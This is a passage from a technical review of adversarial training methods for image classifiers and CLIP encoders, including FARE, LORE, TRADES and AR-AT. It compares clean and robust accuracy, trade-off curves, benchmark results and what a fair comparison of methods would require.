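On ImageNet, TeCoA has higher clean accuracy and robustness than FARE. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy, with similar robustness at 2/255. The best target thus depends on the task, since labels help with the classes they cover, while the original embeddings preserve what CLIP learned about everything else. Neither blocked gradients nor batch normalisation can account for the difference, which supports the explanation based on targets. The comparison isn't perfect, because the methods also use different loss functions and attacks.

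Keeping the embeddings also lets a robust encoder replace the original in a larger system without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA, a chatbot that can discuss images and relies on CLIP's image encoder. With their encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 71.1 on clean images, but rose from about 2 to 33 under attack. With the TeCoA encoder, the average was 61.6 on clean images and 28.3 under attack.

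A fixed target still doesn't prevent a loss of clean accuracy. FARE's loss compares only attacked images with the original embeddings, and if the encoder can't match them all, the embeddings of clean images may drift as well. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, added a limit on this drift:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

A small extra network sets how strongly training enforces the limit for each image. A larger ρ allows more drift in exchange for robustness. On the same kind of 13-dataset average, a smaller CLIP encoder had 64.0% clean accuracy before fine-tuning and 0% accuracy under attack at 2/255. After training at that budget, it had 54.1% clean accuracy and 26.7% under attack with FARE, and 57.0% and 29.6% with LORE. At a training budget of 4/255, LORE's lead in clean accuracy grew to 5.5 points. The limit resembles the tie to an ordinary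 model in robust self-training.

Results for the same method vary widely between teams. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, report that FARE training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 59.69% to 48.79% and gave 14.00% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Khodabandeh and colleagues started from almost the same clean accuracy and, at the same budget, got 56.6% clean accuracy and 27.8% under stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues trained with only two attack steps, so their version of FARE is probably a weak baseline.

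It is also unclear whether embeddings are always the best thing to match. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that penalising drift from the original embeddings clearly improved clean accuracy. But in an earlier method, PMG-AFT, matching logits improved both clean and robust accuracy, while matching embeddings improved neither. The target does not have to be frozen either. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) aligns an encoder's own clean and adversarial embeddings, applying stop-gradient to each side in turn, and reports better robustness than earlier robust versions of CLIP.

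Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the source of FARE's remaining loss by replacing parts of the original CLIP with the matching parts of a FARE encoder. On one set of photographs, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. On a flower dataset that FARE had not been trained on, replacing more of the deeper layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy. They therefore froze all of CLIP's weights, blurred the input slightly and fixed the output of the first attention module to a constant pattern. Averaged over 16 datasets, this gave 10.8% higher clean accuracy and 4.4% higher robust accuracy than FARE.

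## Telling a better trade-off from another setting of the same one

AR-AT and the teacher methods beat TRADES by several points of clean accuracy. Weakening the penalty in TRADES can also raise its clean accuracy, but this reduces its robustness. A new method improves the trade-off only if no setting of the older method matches it on both clean accuracy and robustness.

### Trade-off curves and the sum score

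A trade-off curve plots a method's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy as one setting varies, such as the penalty weight β or the perturbation budget used in training. The perturbation budget used in testing stays at 8/255. Changing the setting moves the result along the curve. A real improvement shifts the curve, so that clean accuracy is higher at the same robust accuracy.

Waseda and colleagues follow the common practice of ranking methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy. But this sum can change a lot along a single method's trade-off curve. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising β from 0.1 to 3 in TRADES increased the sum from 117.8 to 133.5.

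The sum can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new method reached 90% clean and 38% robust accuracy in the same test. Its sum of 128 would be 5.5 points lower than that of TRADES at β = 3. But at 90% clean accuracy, TRADES would have about 32% robust accuracy, estimated by linear interpolation between its results at β = 0.1 and β = 0.4. The new method's robust accuracy would therefore be about six points higher at the same clean accuracy.

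Adding the two accuracies is fair only where gaining one point of clean accuracy means losing one point of robust accuracy. For this reason, Bunzel argues against any single score and reports the two accuracies side by side. Suzuki and colleagues proposed measuring a method's distance from a curve based on existing methods. This is closer to the right test, but Waseda and colleagues note that the curve typically comes from large WideResNets. It lies too far beyond all the ResNet-18 results to fit on their plots.

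### Weight perturbation and weight averaging

The strongest version of TRADES that Waseda and colleagues tested at several training budgets also uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the combined objective, which in the notation used so far is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\nu_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{CE}\big(p_{\theta+\nu}(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta+\nu}(x_i)\,\|\,p_{\theta+\nu}(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

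Here θ_l stands for the weights of layer l and ν_l for the change to them. With γ = 0.01, a layer whose weights have a Euclidean length of 20 can change by at most 0.2. The program finds the adversarial images, then a small weight change that raises the loss on them. It computes the gradient at the changed weights, undoes the change, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Adversarial weight perturbation favours weights around which the loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced the technique, found that flatness is closely related to the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Ye and colleagues measured that the technique made each pass through the data take 19% longer than in plain adversarial training.

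Weight averaging takes less computation. The program keeps a second copy of the network and, in one common version, moves each of the copy's weights 0.5% of the way towards the trained network's current value after every update. The copy reflects roughly the last 200 updates, and researchers test it instead of the trained network.

### Clean accuracy at equal robustness

Waseda and colleagues varied the training budget for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results in percent. Every row uses AutoAttack at 8/255.

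| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | 4/255 | 89.36 | 50.67 | 140.03 |
| TRADES with AWP | 5/255 | 87.76 | 52.63 | 140.39 |
| TRADES with AWP | 6/255 | 86.79 | 53.92 | 140.71 |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 84.88 | 55.35 | 140.23 |
| LBGAT | 8/255 | 88.28 | 52.49 | 140.77 |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81 | 51.19 | 142.00 |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83 | 52.60 | 142.43 |

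AR-AT at 9/255 is as robust as TRADES with AWP at 5/255 and has 2.1 points more clean accuracy. Default TRADES reached 84.33% clean and 51.75% robust accuracy, and AR-AT beats it by 5.5 points and almost one point respectively. More than half of that lead therefore disappears when TRADES is trained with weight perturbation and a smaller perturbation budget. AR-AT leads LBGAT by 1.6 points.

The remaining two points look like a real shift of the curve. AR-AT at its default budget also beats TRADES with AWP at 4/255 on both measures. Between 4/255 and 8/255, TRADES with AWP loses almost exactly one point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains, so the sum happens to give the right answer here. AR-AT's curve has only two data points, so it is unclear whether the lead lasts at 55% robust accuracy.

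The size of the shift is uncertain in both directions. With weight averaging, AR-AT reached 90.06% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher than that of TRADES with AWP at 6/255, but the TRADES networks had no averaging. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-10 from the original AWP paper, presumably the TRADES version, at 85.36% and 56.17%, which is 0.5 and 0.8 points better than the default network in the table. If the whole curve moved up by that much, AR-AT's lead without averaging would shrink from two points to less than one.

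These comparisons omit a stronger method. RobustBench also lists a WideResNet-34-10 from a 2022 paper, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, with 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy and no extra training images. AR-AT with averaging has 1.4 points more clean accuracy but 3.8 points less robust accuracy. On ResNet-18, it has 0.7 points more clean accuracy and 2.2 points less robust accuracy. At an exchange rate of about one point of clean accuracy for one point of robust accuracy, the augmentation method has the better trade-off on both networks.

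On CIFAR-100, AR-AT's advantage is probably larger. With averaging, its WideResNet-34-10 reached 72.37% clean and 27.31% robust accuracy, while a combination of TRADES, weight perturbation and random weight noise reached 64.71% and 30.20%. Even if the combination could trade each point of its extra robustness for a point of clean accuracy, it would reach only about 67.6% clean accuracy, almost five points below AR-AT. But nobody has published a sweep of training budgets that would confirm that rate on this dataset.

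### Robust overfitting and weak baselines

For plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues report 86.06% clean accuracy and 46.26% AutoAttack accuracy, while Ye and colleagues report 85.74% and 51.84%. Ye and colleagues' network is 5.6 points more robust at nearly the same clean accuracy, which is a bigger difference than most new methods produce.

One likely cause is robust overfitting. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then falls, while the network keeps improving on attacked training images. The result then depends on which epoch's network the researchers test. When Ye and colleagues trained a smaller WideResNet for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, PGD accuracy fell markedly after epoch 100. Weight perturbation greatly reduced this decline.

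Ye and colleagues avoided most of this damage by keeping the network with the highest PGD accuracy on the test images. Using the test images to choose the network probably explains only a fraction of the difference. Waseda and colleagues ran a simple public implementation with settings taken from the Mądry laboratory's software. If they tested the network from the last epoch, robust overfitting could explain most of the gap. Waseda and colleagues' figure is also not unusual for the older recipe, since Mądry and colleagues' own network scores 44.04% on RobustBench.

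The training schedule can also favour one method over another. AR-AT trains for 100 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, so robust overfitting can develop for only 25 epochs after the first drop, compared with 100 in the schedule Ye and colleagues used. Waseda and colleagues ran TRADES, MART and LBGAT with each method's official code and default settings, so the methods in their comparison differ in schedule as well as in loss.

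### More images and larger networks

The largest improvements on both measures have come from data and scale. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which learns to produce new images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 training images alone and used the images it generated as additional training data. The table compares their networks with two earlier ones that they cite. An epoch is 50,000 images in every row, and in rows that list generated images, 70% to 80% of those 50,000 are generated.

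| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million, older diffusion model | 800 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million, newer model | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million, newer model | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million, newer model | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
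| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, newer model | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The first two rows use almost the same training recipe and differ mainly in the diffusion model. The better images added 4.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.2 points of robust accuracy, more than AR-AT's gain at equal robustness. For the largest network, using generated images and training for ten times as many epochs together added 8 points of clean accuracy and 13.6 points of robust accuracy. Over five runs with one million images, both accuracies varied by less than 0.2 points, so these gains are reliable. Wang and colleagues found that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting, which fits the idea that too few images limit adversarial training.

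Training with generated images also recovers much of the lost clean accuracy. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78% clean accuracy, only 2.3 points above the robust network trained with 20 million generated images. The true gap may be larger, because the ordinary network might also have improved with generated images. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. AR-AT with averaging, which used a much smaller network and no generated images, comes within three points of that clean accuracy but is 15 points less robust.

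Bartoldson and colleagues scaled this approach up to 300 million generated images and a WideResNet-94-16, which reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. To predict what further scaling would bring, they trained networks of many sizes and fitted the test loss to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, a and b are constants, while B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as training their best network took.

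The choice of network also matters. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs on real and generated CIFAR-10 images. It reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. A smaller transformer had 94.40% clean accuracy and 73.77% under PGD when generated images made up nine tenths of its training data, but only 77.16% and 56.85% without them.

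### Current leaders and the invariance penalty

AutoAttack alone can still overstate a gain. As of April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench, which did not include Wu and colleagues' transformer. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the leading network after training, seemed to raise its AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered the figure to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. RobustBench records the same outcome on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.67% of the network it modifies.

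The leading systems use the ordinary TRADES loss as their invariance penalty. Wang and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues both set β = 5, and Wu and colleagues chose β = 3 for CIFAR-10. When they trained the smaller transformer on a large amount of data, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.22% to 70.69%. None of these experiments removed the penalty while keeping the data, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes.

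Changing the penalty seems to matter less when there is plenty of data. With a WideResNet-34-10 and no generated images, the revised Kullback-Leibler loss of Cui and colleagues reached 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, which is 0.9 points more robust accuracy than the AWP network at equal clean accuracy. With a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million generated images, it reached 92.16% and 67.73%. Wang and colleagues' network, trained using TRADES and the same number of generated images, had 0.3 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points less robust accuracy, so the two results could be points on the same trade-off curve. AR-AT might also gain less with generated images, but Waseda and colleagues trained it only on the original datasets.

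*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) aligned a classifier's representations with those of a diffusion model and found consistent improvements beyond those from generated images. This alignment resembles the teacher methods more than an ordinary invariance penalty.

Another recent line of work reduces the resources needed for adversarial training by updating only a few weights of a pretrained network. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) runs one epoch to find the weights with the largest adversarial gradients, then trains the top 5% of those in the main layers and freezes the rest. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this gave 82.55% clean and 41.61% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 85.04% and 41.16% when all weights were trained. With the TRADES loss, it gave 87.00% and 41.04%, compared with 86.24% and 41.38%.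 The method reduced peak memory by 15% but left training time unchanged. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't eliminate the trade-off, and the mixed results suggest that it reduces memory use more than it improves the trade-off.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test of AR-AT against TRADES would train both at several budgets, until their curves cover the same range of robust accuracy, and compare clean accuracy at equal robustness. Either both methods or neither would use weight perturbation and averaging, and both would need the same network, images, data augmentation, amount of computation and tuning effort. Researchers could limit robust overfitting without using the test set by choosing each network on held-out training images, as Wang and colleagues did with 1,024 images.

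Repeated runs matter because the differences are small. AR-AT's robust accuracy on the WideResNet-34-10 varied by about 0.5 points between runs, a quarter of its lead at equal robustness. The limited number of test images adds further uncertainty. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, though comparing two networks on the same images reduces the error of the difference. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three attacks and a quarter of the test images to save computation. Its robust accuracies were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

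The test would then run the full AutoAttack on every network, plus an attack adapted to any unusual part of its design. This is feasible for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-34-10, a network that Waseda and colleagues trained with AR-AT in about ten hours on one A100 graphics processor. Two methods, five budgets and three runs each would make 30 networks, or roughly 400 hours of training if both methods used weight perturbation. Repeating the test with a million generated images would take several times more computation, but it would show whether AR-AT's advantage persists when data are plentiful.
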